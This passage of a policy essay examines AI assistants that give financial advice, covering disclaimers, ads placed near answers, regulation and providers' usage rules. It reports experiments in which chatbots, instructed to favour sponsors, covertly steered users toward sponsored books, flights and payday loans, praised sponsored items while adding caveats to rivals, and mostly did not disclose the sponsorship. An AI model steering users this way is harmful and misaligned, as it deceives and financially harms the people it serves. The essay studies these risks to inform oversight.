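These findings do not establish that disclaimers have failed, because neither survey recorded whether respondents had seen a disclaimer or its wording. People who use AI for their finances have presumably seen more disclaimers than other people, and they know no more about their rights. But people who assume that they are protected may be more willing to use AI for their finances. And "this is not financial advice" does not mention the ombudsman, so a user could read it every day, believe it, and still answer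 Yonder's question incorrectly.

The wording of the July survey also leaves room for doubt, because "AI-generated financial information" could include a chatbot that a regulated bank provides in its app. A respondent thinking of her bank's chatbot would have had some reason to call the information regulated. Yonder's question named ChatGPT and Gemini, so its results are a better guide to what people misunderstand about general-purpose assistants.

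Surveys are also weak evidence of what people do with the answers. Yonder surveyed people who had used AI to shop for financial products. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. But respondents may have wanted to sound careful, and someone who compares a suggestion with a website can still follow bad advice if the website repeats the same mistake.

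To find out what disclaimers do, a researcher would have to assign them at random, giving some users the usual wording, some a different wording and some none. The researcher could then compare what the groups believed about their rights, how much they volunteered about their debts and plans, and what they bought. A provider could run this trial much more easily than a regulator, because the provider controls the product and can see the conversations.

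### Placement, timing and wording

Moving a warning seems to matter less than rewriting it. Johnson and colleagues put warnings at the top or bottom of an advertisement and found no difference in how likely people were to buy the fund. People were more likely to remember the SEC's standard sentence when it was at the bottom (71%) than at the top (48%). In the experiments by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, the standard warning didn't help even though it stayed in view for all 60 decisions. Nobody can heed a warning on a help page they never open, but once people can see a warning, making it more prominent appears to achieve little.

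There is less evidence on when to show a disclaimer. Users forget a notice at sign-up and soon stop noticing one that appears under every reply. The best moment may be just before the user acts, such as when she is about to follow a link to a brokerage, because the warning then concerns a decision she is making. The work of Sah and colleagues also gives some support for a pause, since people felt less pressure when they could change their minds. None of these studies tested either idea with an AI assistant.

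The rest of a conversation can also undermine an early warning, as it did in Westpac's sales calls. An assistant that disclaims personal advice and then writes "given your age, this fund is right for you" sends an equally mixed message, and the user will probably give more weight to the sentence about her.

### Notice of legal status and protection against bad advice

In October, the FCA asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". A disclaimer might serve to tell users that they lack the protections that come with regulated advice, or to keep them from acting on a bad answer. The FCA did not separate these two purposes, and the case for disclaimers is much stronger for the first.

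Only 40% of consumers knew that they had no formal route to complain. This fact is simple and doesn't depend on the user's age or the quality of the reply, so a standard sentence can state it accurately. Existing wording does this badly, and ASIC's experience with the general advice warning suggests that a label such as "not regulated advice" would also confuse many people. A clearer disclaimer would name the consequence: "If you lose money by following this answer, you cannot take your case to the Financial Ombudsman Service." Johnson and colleagues' test of strong wording shows that a direct statement can change people's beliefs, even when it has little effect on their choices.

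Knowing this could still help a user who does not change her mind about the fund. She might invest less at first, keep a record of the conversation, or pay for advice on a large decision, such as what to do with her retirement savings. But most people would not hire an adviser regardless of the notice, given the cost. An accurate notice would correct their false belief but would not change the answer they received.

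There is little evidence that the disclaimers now in use protect people from bad advice. They do not supply the facts that the assistant failed to ask for, and they appear under good and bad answers alike, so they do not help users tell the two apart. "Proportionate" could be the most useful word in the FCA's request if providers took it to mean a specific warning when an assistant has named a fund without knowing the user's debts or plans, and no warning when it has only explained what a bond is. "Consistent" could undermine this if providers took it to mean the same sentence under every answer, which people learn to ignore.

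The FCA can cheaply check whether the disclaimers it requested have informed users, because it already has a baseline. It could have Yonder repeat the April question in a year, ask which respondents had seen a disclaimer, and see whether more than April's 40% answered correctly. A higher figure would not prove that the disclaimers were responsible. But if the figure stayed at 40% after every major assistant had added one, the FCA would have good reason to require different wording. To learn whether users were also making better investments, it would need data on what they bought.

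## What does paid promotion near an answer change?

A disclaimer warns the user that an answer may be wrong, but not that someone may have paid to influence what she sees. Payment could affect the woman with $80,000 in five ways, and OpenAI's principle of answer independence covers only some of them.

| Route | What she might see | Does answer independence rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad below an untouched answer | A brokerage's ad under a reply that would have been the same without it | No |
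| An ad chosen from the conversation | An ad for retirement accounts, because she mentioned retiring | No |
| Sponsored text inside the answer | A sentence in the reply praising a sponsor's fund | Yes |
| A model that its provider instructs or trains to favour a sponsor | A reply that recommends the sponsor's fund over a cheaper one | Yes, if the sponsor is an advertiser |
| Product decisions shaped by revenue | A style of reply that sends more people to brokerages | Unclear |

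OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it optimises those answers for what is most helpful to the user. But an answer can still make an ad more relevant to the conversation. If ChatGPT tells a user to open a brokerage account, for example, a brokerage's ad may look like the next step in the advice.

The promise also covers only ads. It doesn't mention referral fees, which OpenAI could earn if users applied for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT. It doesn't cover companies that reach the model without paying OpenAI, either. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines one such channel, ads served through MCP servers, which are outside tools that an assistant can call for data. If one of these tools returned a list of funds with a paid entry marked "sponsored", the model would receive the label, but the user would learn of it only if the model included it in its answer.

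### Do people notice the ads?

In March 2026, about six weeks after it began testing ads, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. These results are reassuring if users noticed the ads and did not mind them, but users may have rarely dismissed the ads because they did not notice them. OpenAI published no figures that would show which explanation is right.

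In June, OpenAI changed the label on ChatGPT's ads from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right side of each ad, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). Earlier research on native advertising, which imitates the articles around it, suggests that a label's wording and position affect whether people recognise an ad. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a sponsored article, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. People were more likely to recognise it when the label used explicit words such as "advertising", and they noticed a label in the middle of the page more often than one at the top. ChatGPT's ads should be easier to recognise because they appear in a separate box and OpenAI forbids advertisers to imitate its interface.

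*LLMAdBench* (2026) inserts the same ad before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with or without a label, and asks people which version they prefer. The results could help a company make ads less annoying, but they would be a poor guide to protecting users, because a reader may prefer the version whose ad she overlooked.

There is some evidence that position alone has little effect on what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a search engine listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot put them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, which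 was not a significant difference. A labelled ad below an answer is less prominent than the first item in a list of recommendations, so its effect could be even smaller.

### Why expensive funds can pay more for ads

Even if few people click on an ad, it matters which firms' ads they see. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how OpenAI sells ad space. Advertisers bid for views or clicks, OpenAI weighs the bids by relevance, and the winner pays an amount set by the competing bids rather than by its own maximum.

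Microsoft's Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose an ad and introduces it with an "ad voice", a short text explaining how the ad relates to what the user asked. A user could easily mistake this text for the assistant's own recommendation.

A firm that earns more from each customer can afford to bid more for an ad. On an $80,000 investment, a fund that charges 0.75% a year collects about $600 in the first year, while one that charges 0.05% collects about $40. Weighting bids by relevance does not correct for this, because both funds are equally relevant to someone who asks which fund to buy.

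Suppose the two funds hold the same investments, which grow by 5% a year before fees, and the woman leaves her money untouched for 20 years:

- In the cheap fund, her money grows by 4.95% a year, and she ends up with about $210,300.
- In the expensive fund, it grows by 4.25% a year, and she ends up with about $183,900.

The extra 0.70 percentage points cost her about $26,000. Most of this loss comes late, because she also loses the growth each year's fee would have earned. When she retired in four years, she would be only about $2,600 behind. She might never notice, because funds deduct their fees from returns instead of billing her.

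An expensive fund could still lose the auction if few people clicked on its ad or if index fund companies bid heavily to gain customers. No experiment appears to have tested whether ads chosen from financial conversations lead people to more expensive funds.

### What if the answer itself is sponsored?

Salvi and colleagues also told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. With this instruction, 61.2% chose one, more than twice as many as when the chatbot only listed those books first. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only 22.3% of participants said they had noticed any bias.

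The models praised nearly every sponsored book. They also wrote less about the other books and included more caveats about them. This treatment of the other books predicted people's choices better than praise did. Since the researchers did not vary these tactics separately, they can't be sure which ones influenced those choices.

An assistant could easily do the same with funds, by warning that a cheap index fund "will fall when the market falls" and omitting that warning for the sponsor's fund. Both descriptions might be accurate, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

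When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% noticed any bias. A company could therefore make its persuasion less obvious and still influence many choices.

In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". People still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less than in the unlabelled version. That reduction was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. The two versions belonged to separate studies that ran a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

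The books cost about $7 on average, and the researchers chose the sponsored ones at random, so people who followed the chatbot did not necessarily get a worse book. They were about as willing as the other participants to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Choosing a fund is different because a high fee does lasting harm. People might be more careful with $80,000 than with $7, but they usually know more about which books they enjoy than about which funds are good.

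In an older study, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also found that people overlooked sponsored text. They tested a chatbot that wove personalised product ads into its answers, dividing 179 people among versions with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads. Of those shown labelled ads, 49% noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but called the practice manipulative once they learned of it. High ratings from users are therefore weak evidence that an assistant is free of paid influence.

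### Can a better disclosure work?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that the effect of a disclosure depends heavily on what it reveals. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, such as a tax or a change in the law. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label probably told people nothing new, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot.

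A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also thought the conversation was more manipulative and argued back more.

This looks more encouraging than the result for labelled books, but the two disclosures differed. The card explained exactly how the chatbot would try to persuade people, whereas the "Sponsored" label only identified the promoted books. The subject may matter too, because people have more reason to resist an argument about policy than a suggestion about what to read.

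An equivalent card for investments might read, "We have told this assistant to recommend funds from companies that pay us, even when cheaper funds are available." A company that had to show this would probably lose customers or change the instruction, much as some of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers rejected incentives they would have had to disclose. But a card is reliable only if the company describes its instructions accurately, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit.

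### Do models put the sponsor first?

Salvi and colleagues directly ordered the models to persuade. Other researchers used weaker instructions to see how the models would balance a sponsor's interest against the user's.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants. In the system prompt (the operator's instructions, given before the conversation), the researchers named certain airlines as sponsors and told the models to favour them. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

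The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose details suggested they were well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). If a financial assistant behaved this way, wealthy clients would get worse advice than poorer ones, and users who linked their accounts would show it how much they could afford to overpay.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in this test.

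The most worrying test for personal finance involved a user in serious money trouble. Wu and colleagues asked the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so, while the other models each recommended the loans more than 60% of the time. OpenAI bans ads in conversations about serious financial hardship, which should keep ChatGPT's users out of this situation if its systems recognise the hardship.

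Telling models to put users first worked for many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interest. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may respond better. A provider would still need to test such an instruction before relying on it.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in May on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively.

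The woman with $80,000 could try the same thing by asking ChatGPT to compare several funds' fees, holdings and risks before it recommends one. This would probably help her less than it helped the travellers, because the travel models were always given the cheaper flight as an option. An assistant comparing funds has to choose a handful from thousands, and a biased model could leave out the cheapest ones.

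Both OpenAI models in the replication promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any reply containing certain phrases as promotion, so some of these replies may have been warnings against the loans. They estimated that fewer than 2% were, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to support that estimate. Even if 10% were warnings, the models would still have promoted the loans in most trials.

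### One point or twenty-one?

By design, the model in these experiments always had something to sell and the user was always interested. A covert sponsor might rarely get such a good opportunity in everyday use.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used the researchers' own chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued, whenever it could do so naturally, against their existing views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

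The covert campaign moved opinion on a hypothetical ballot proposal by about 1 percentage point, while the single conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a fuller measure of opinion showed a very small effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. When it raised the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

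This is good evidence about one kind of investment promotion, in which a chatbot slips a sponsor's fund into conversations about holidays and recipes. Such promotion would probably persuade few people and might annoy them. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

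But the woman with $80,000 asks which fund to buy, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention one. She may also have no opinion yet, whereas the political chatbot argued against what people already thought. If a sponsor influenced ChatGPT's recommendation to her, the 21-point result and the book experiment would be better guides to how it would affect her choice than the 1-point result.

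Even so, the survey results might overstate how many people would buy the fund. Buying a fund takes more steps than changing a survey answer, and it puts savings at risk. A saver may look the fund up or talk to her family first, or never get round to buying it. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with real investments, so the size of the effect on purchases is unknown.

A small effect could still be worth a lot to a sponsor. Suppose an assistant advised a million savers with $80,000 each, and paid influence moved 1% of them from the fund charging 0.05% to the one charging 0.75%. Those 10,000 people would pay the sponsor about $6 million in the first year. After 20 years, they would together have about $260 million less than if they had chosen the cheaper fund.

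### When revenue shapes the product

A provider could favour sponsors without telling its model to do so. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT, one that usually told people with credit card debt to pay it off first and one that more often discussed where to invest. The second might produce more clicks on brokerage ads. If OpenAI chose it for that reason, advertisers would have affected the answers, even though no ad had influenced any particular reply.

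OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness should rule out choosing between versions based on ad revenue, but the company does not say how it measures helpfulness or whether ad revenue plays any part in the choice. There is no evidence that it has chosen a version for this reason. Schwab's robo-adviser shows how revenue could influence such decisions, because the firm's need for revenue determined how much cash clients held.

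Qiu and Mei suggest measuring commercial influence by comparing what the system does with what it would have done without the commercial interest. In their notation, the effect is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The term do(π) means the provider applies the commercial influence, and do(∅) means it does not. If a model recommended a sponsor's fund in 12% of replies with the influence and 7% without it, the effect would be five percentage points.

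The second figure is difficult to obtain. Auditors could ask a model the same questions every month and watch for changes, using counts like Choukhmane and colleagues' tally of Vanguard products in GPT-5.2's replies as a baseline. But if a later model named Vanguard more or less often, the reason could be new training data rather than a commercial deal. Only the provider has both versions and knows why it chose one.

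Qiu and Mei also distinguish promoting a product from subtler kinds of influence, such as changing how a model frames a subject, what it prompts users to do, and what they come to want over time. An assistant that made frequent trading seem normal would help brokerages in general without naming any, and users couldn't learn this from a label on a single reply.

Advertising also pays for things that users value. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models what happens when a regulator limits ads at a company that offers both an ad-supported plan and paid plans. Users of the ad-supported plan would benefit if nothing else changed, but the company would earn less from them and have less reason to give them a good model. The limit could also affect subscribers, because the quality of the ad-supported plan determines how much the company must offer to persuade people to pay more. For someone with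 a question about her savings, a weaker model without ads could be worse than a stronger one with a clearly separate ad below the answer.

### Who has to disclose a payment?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for deceptive advertising whether or not the company is an investment adviser. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

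Wu and colleagues cite the FTC's 2020 complaint against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU presented its rankings as objective while lenders paid for higher positions. LendEDU settled for $350,000. If ChatGPT ranked funds by what their managers paid and presented the list as its own judgment, the case would be very similar. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers would make its position even worse.

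The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the FTC Act to recommendations. An advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the person recommending a product and its seller that the audience would not expect, such as a payment. An endorsement is any advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A paid recommendation in ChatGPT's own words would probably qualify. The 2023 version of the guides also covers endorsers that only appear to be a person or an institution.

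A labelled ad below an answer is much easier to defend than a sponsored recommendation inside one, because the ad openly comes from the advertiser. The FTC judges a disclosure by whether people notice and understand it, so if a provider put sponsored recommendations inside answers, the experiments on books and woven-in ads could help the FTC argue that a small label was not enough.

The SEC's marketing rule applies to registered investment advisers, including robo-advisers. A robo-adviser that buys an ordinary ad must not make misleading claims in it. If it pays someone to recommend it or refer clients to it, clients must also be told, clearly and prominently, that the promoter was paid and has a conflict of interest. The robo-adviser must disclose the main terms of the payment, oversee the promotion and, if it pays the promoter more than $1,000 in a year, have a written agreement with them.

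A robo-adviser that paid OpenAI for each client ChatGPT sent it would probably have to meet the requirements of the SEC's marketing rule. The rule makes the adviser responsible for compliance, even though OpenAI would control what ChatGPT said. The adviser would therefore need a way to check thousands of conversations that it cannot see. The rule does not apply to a brokerage promoting its trading app, but FINRA requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced.

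Under section 21 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, a business may not communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and customers who invested because of an unlawful promotion can often get their money back. Since February 2024, most authorised firms have also needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. Promotions must also be clear, fair and not misleading.

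An authorised brokerage could therefore advertise its own services below a ChatGPT answer in Britain, if OpenAI accepted the ad. A paid recommendation inside the answer would be harder to justify. Britain exempts businesses that only pass on someone else's message, but ChatGPT would have written the recommendation. An authorised firm would also struggle to approve the text beforehand, because the model writes each reply when the user asks.

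The British rule does not depend on whether the reply counts as personal advice, so it could apply to a general-purpose chatbot even if the FCA is right that such chatbots are outside the advice rules. But a neutral explanation of how funds work is not an inducement to invest, and the law exempts many generic promotions that identify no provider. Payment from a fund company would make it much harder to argue that ChatGPT was only giving information.

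### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

In July 2023, the SEC voted three to two to propose a stricter rule on conflicts of interest in software. The proposal covered brokers and investment advisers that used technology, including apps and chatbots, to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, worried that a firm could design its software to increase its own revenue as well as serve the customer's interest, and that a single model could repeat that bias across a huge number of accounts.

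The firm would have had to:

1. Examine how it used the technology with investors, and identify any use that took the firm's own interests into account.
2. Decide whether the technology put those interests ahead of investors'.
3. Eliminate the effect of any such conflict, or neutralise it.

A brokerage whose chatbot considered how much the firm earned from each fund could have removed that information from the system, or kept it and changed the system so that it no longer put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. Disclosing the conflict would not have solved the problem on its own.

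Brokers, advisers and technology companies objected that the definition of technology was so broad it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They argued that firms would have to document harmless tools and might abandon useful ones, such as programs that remind customers to save. Many also objected that the SEC was abandoning its usual approach, under which a client can accept a conflict of interest after full disclosure. They said existing duties covered misconduct involving software.

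The strongest complaint was that the definition was too broad, and the SEC could have addressed it by narrowing the definition. The argument for relying on disclosure looks weaker now than in 2023, because the warning and labels helped so little in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results somewhat support disclosure, but only when it reveals far more than firms normally disclose.

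Opponents also questioned whether Congress had given the SEC the power to make such a rule. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rules for advisers to private funds, which rested partly on the same section of the Advisers Act. The decision made the SEC's opponents more confident, though it was a limited threat to a rule about ordinary investors because the court read that section as protecting retail customers.

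The SEC, under Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. It said it did not intend to adopt final rules and would have to issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. An adviser's chatbot may therefore still take the firm's revenue into account if the client gives informed consent and the advice is in her best interest.

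## What would an assistant have to do to meet an adviser's duties?

Most of an adviser's duties depend on what is reasonable for a particular client, which makes them hard to test directly, but a tester can count how often an assistant names a fund before it knows about the user's debts, or how often it lists a sponsor's fund first. A model could pass all these tests and still advise someone badly in a case the testers didn't anticipate. But testers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times with one detail changed, which isn't practical with a human adviser.

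| Duty | What the assistant or its provider does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Asks for missing facts before naming a product or type of product | Simulated users who reveal their age, debts and plans only when asked |
| Care | Fits the recommendation to the facts | Pairs of users who differ in one important fact |
| Care | States what it does not know | Profiles with one important fact deleted |
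| Care | Gives general information when the user withholds facts | Simulated users who decline to answer |
| Loyalty | Recommends the same products with or without a sponsor | The same questions under both conditions |
| Loyalty | Shows no ad beside a personal recommendation | A sample of real conversations |
| Accountability | Can reconstruct, explain and correct its advice | Trial complaints that testers follow from start to finish |

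### Asking first

A human adviser has an hour with a new client, but a chatbot's user can leave at any moment. If each question drove away 5% of the remaining users (an invented figure), about 37% would leave over nine questions and about 23% over five. An assistant should therefore start with the questions most likely to change its advice: when the user will need the money, what she owes and at what interest rates, what else she has to live on, and how large a loss she could afford. In the United States it should also ask what kind of account holds the money, because withdrawing from a retirement account to pay off a credit card can create a tax bill.

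The assistant then has to use the answers. A tester can check this with two simulated users who are identical except that one retires in four years and the other in thirty. Even without knowing the perfect portfolio for either user, the tester can expect the assistant to recommend a lower proportion of shares to the one who retires sooner. The same method can check whether the advice changes with details that should make no difference, such as whether a user mentions being a man or a woman.

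These paired tests also help show which information contributed to a recommendation and how much. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, argues that AI tools at registered firms need to identify this in a form that a professional can check. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how it reached the recommendation. Changing one fact and seeing whether the advice changes is better evidence.

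If a user declines to answer the assistant's questions, the assistant can give her general information without presenting any fund as a good choice for her, since it has no basis for doing so. Some people will object that this is paternalistic because an adult who wants the name of a fund should be able to get one, but she remains free to buy whatever she likes.

A model that refused every question about money would never recommend an unsuitable fund, so testers also have to count unhelpful refusals. They could check whether each simulated user got advice she could act on, such as paying off a high-interest debt. A provider would then have to do well on both measures, so it could not protect itself by withdrawing cheap help that many people can't get elsewhere.

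### Keeping sponsors out of the answer

The simplest way to stop a sponsor from influencing an answer is to give the model no information about sponsors, including their names, bids and commissions, either in its instructions or through an outside tool. The provider would also have to ignore ad revenue when deciding how to train the model and which version to release. An auditor could not confirm this from conversations alone and would need to see the records of those decisions.

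To keep ads away from personal recommendations, the provider could check each answer after the assistant writes it and show an ad only if the answer doesn't recommend a product or type of product to the user. The check would make mistakes. If it missed 2% of 200,000 recommendations a month, 4,000 would still appear with ads. A rule against these ads should also cover links that earn the provider a referral fee. Otherwise, the provider could replace the ad with a referral button for opening an account.

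When an assistant lists several funds, it should order them by something that matters to the user, such as yearly fees, and tell her how they are ordered. It should not order them by how much the provider earns.

American law would not necessarily require all this, because an adviser may keep a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. Removing the conflict is still safer for an assistant, because "Sponsored" labels had little effect in the book experiment.

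### What providers' own rules require

OpenAI already restricts tailored financial advice, but mainly when other companies provide it. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids customers to build or offer tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, and they need human review when they automate high-stakes actions in areas such as finance, credit and insurance.

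The October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" and gave legal and medical advice as examples. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* noted that people could still ask OpenAI's models for financial advice, and concluded that the changes were essentially meant to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* said Google and Anthropic protect themselves similarly. The current wording is fairer to ordinary users, since the woman with $80,000 is asking about her own savings, not building a tool for anyone else.

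Under the policy, a start-up that put the same model in a savings app would have to involve a licensed professional or show that its advice needed no licence. The policy does not impose this condition on ChatGPT itself, because it covers only other people's use of OpenAI's services. OpenAI has not described any licensed professional who reviews ChatGPT's answers about linked accounts. OpenAI may have a good legal argument that those answers need no licence, but a start-up giving the same answers could make much the same argument.

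The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is more relevant to what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version on 29 October 2026 organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms. Financial advisers normally ask about a client's circumstances before they recommend anything, so it would be reasonable to read the Spec to mean that ChatGPT should do the same.

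The Spec also covers consequences that a user has overlooked. The model should consider how she might respond to them and may raise them, but should not treat its prediction of her response as her decision (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). That describes fairly well how ChatGPT should mention a credit card debt. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. The $80,000 question would be a better example, because the user has asked for a fund and a careful adviser would not name one yet.

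An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025, included an example in which a user asks, "should I buy Acme stock?" In the answer OpenAI approved, the model declines to give direct financial advice, says that broad index funds serve most people better than individual shares, suggests a licensed professional, and offers to set out the arguments for and against Acme. OpenAI disapproved of an answer that only refused and said the choice depended on the user's goals, timeline and tolerance for risk.

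OpenAI was right to reject the bare refusal, but the approved answer does not ask about goals, timeline or risk either. It also favours a type of fund, which the SEC's staff might consider specific advice. OpenAI gave this section of the Spec "developer" authority, so a company building on the model could override it. Mowshowitz found the 2026 Spec similar in practice to its predecessor, but OpenAI reworded and moved many passages. The example is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's approach in 2025 than to its current rules.

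The October 2025 Spec also said that the model must never steer users towards "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis or omission, but this arguably did not cover a sponsor's agenda. Another section barred the model from quietly applying instructions in a way that would mislead the user, except when the instructions were marked as confidential. A company could have tried to use that exception to promote a fund secretly. A rule for financial advice should not include such an exception.

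Even a perfect Spec would not show that ChatGPT follows it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the 2026 rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' published rules and also describes significant gaps between the rules and the models' behavior.

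Anthropic places more of the burden on businesses that use its model. Its *Usage Policy* sets standards for everyone and adds requirements for high-risk uses. The added requirements include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with AI. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that these requirements apply to financial uses whose output reaches consumers, but not to dealings between businesses. An older, more specific policy required a qualified professional to review financial advice before a consumer saw it, and made the business responsible for the advice's accuracy and appropriateness.

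| Rules | What they expect of the model | What they expect of a business that deploys it | What they expect of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | No direct requirement | Involve a licensed professional in tailored advice that needs a licence | Nothing specific when she asks for herself |
| OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec | Attend to her circumstances, be truthful about uncertainty and follow professional norms | Direct the application within OpenAI's limits | Direct the model within OpenAI's and the developer's limits |
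| Anthropic's high-risk requirements | No direct requirement | Provide human oversight and disclose the use of AI | Nothing specific |

Human review of every answer would suit a small advisory firm much better than a general-purpose assistant. If ten million people a month asked ChatGPT what to invest in, and a professional spent five minutes on each answer, OpenAI would need about 5,200 full-time reviewers, and users would have to wait. Reviewing one answer in 200 would take about 26 people and could still reveal common mistakes, but it would not protect the other 199 users from a bad answer. The assistant would therefore have to meet an adviser's duties without human review most of the time.

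### Who is responsible?

A registered adviser who uses ChatGPT to choose a fund for a client is responsible for the recommendation. Debevoise writes that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence under federal securities law. The adviser's firm should record its reasons, review samples of the advice, and watch for unusual patterns, such as many clients suddenly buying shares in small technology companies.

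Responsibility is less clear when one company develops the model and another deploys it. The deployer knows the client but cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never see the client's details. Anthropic's help page, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, calls safety "a shared responsibility". That is sensible engineering advice, but it is little help to a customer who has lost money and wants to know whom to complain to.

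A workable rule would make the company that provides the service responsible to the customer for the whole answer. OpenAI would be responsible for advice in ChatGPT, and the maker of a savings app would be responsible for advice in the app, even if the app used OpenAI's model. The app's maker could recover money from OpenAI if, for example, OpenAI had hidden a known fault. To take on this liability, the maker would need test results from OpenAI, warning before the model changed, and a statement of any commercial influence on the model's training.

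This would not settle every case, such as when a user connects her own AI agent to a brokerage account and the agent gets a list of funds from a third company. The agent's provider should be responsible for the advice because it wrote the recommendation, while the brokerage would remain responsible for carrying out the trade properly. Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely on outside agents, which is a good reason to name the responsible company before anything goes wrong.

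That company would need a record of what the user disclosed, which model version answered, which alternatives it compared and what it recommended. The record would contain sensitive information, and a user may reasonably want to delete her conversations. The company could store advice records separately, limit who can read them, bar their use for advertising, and delete them after a fixed period. It would also need staff who can investigate complaints and pay compensation, because an apology from the chatbot does not remedy the harm.

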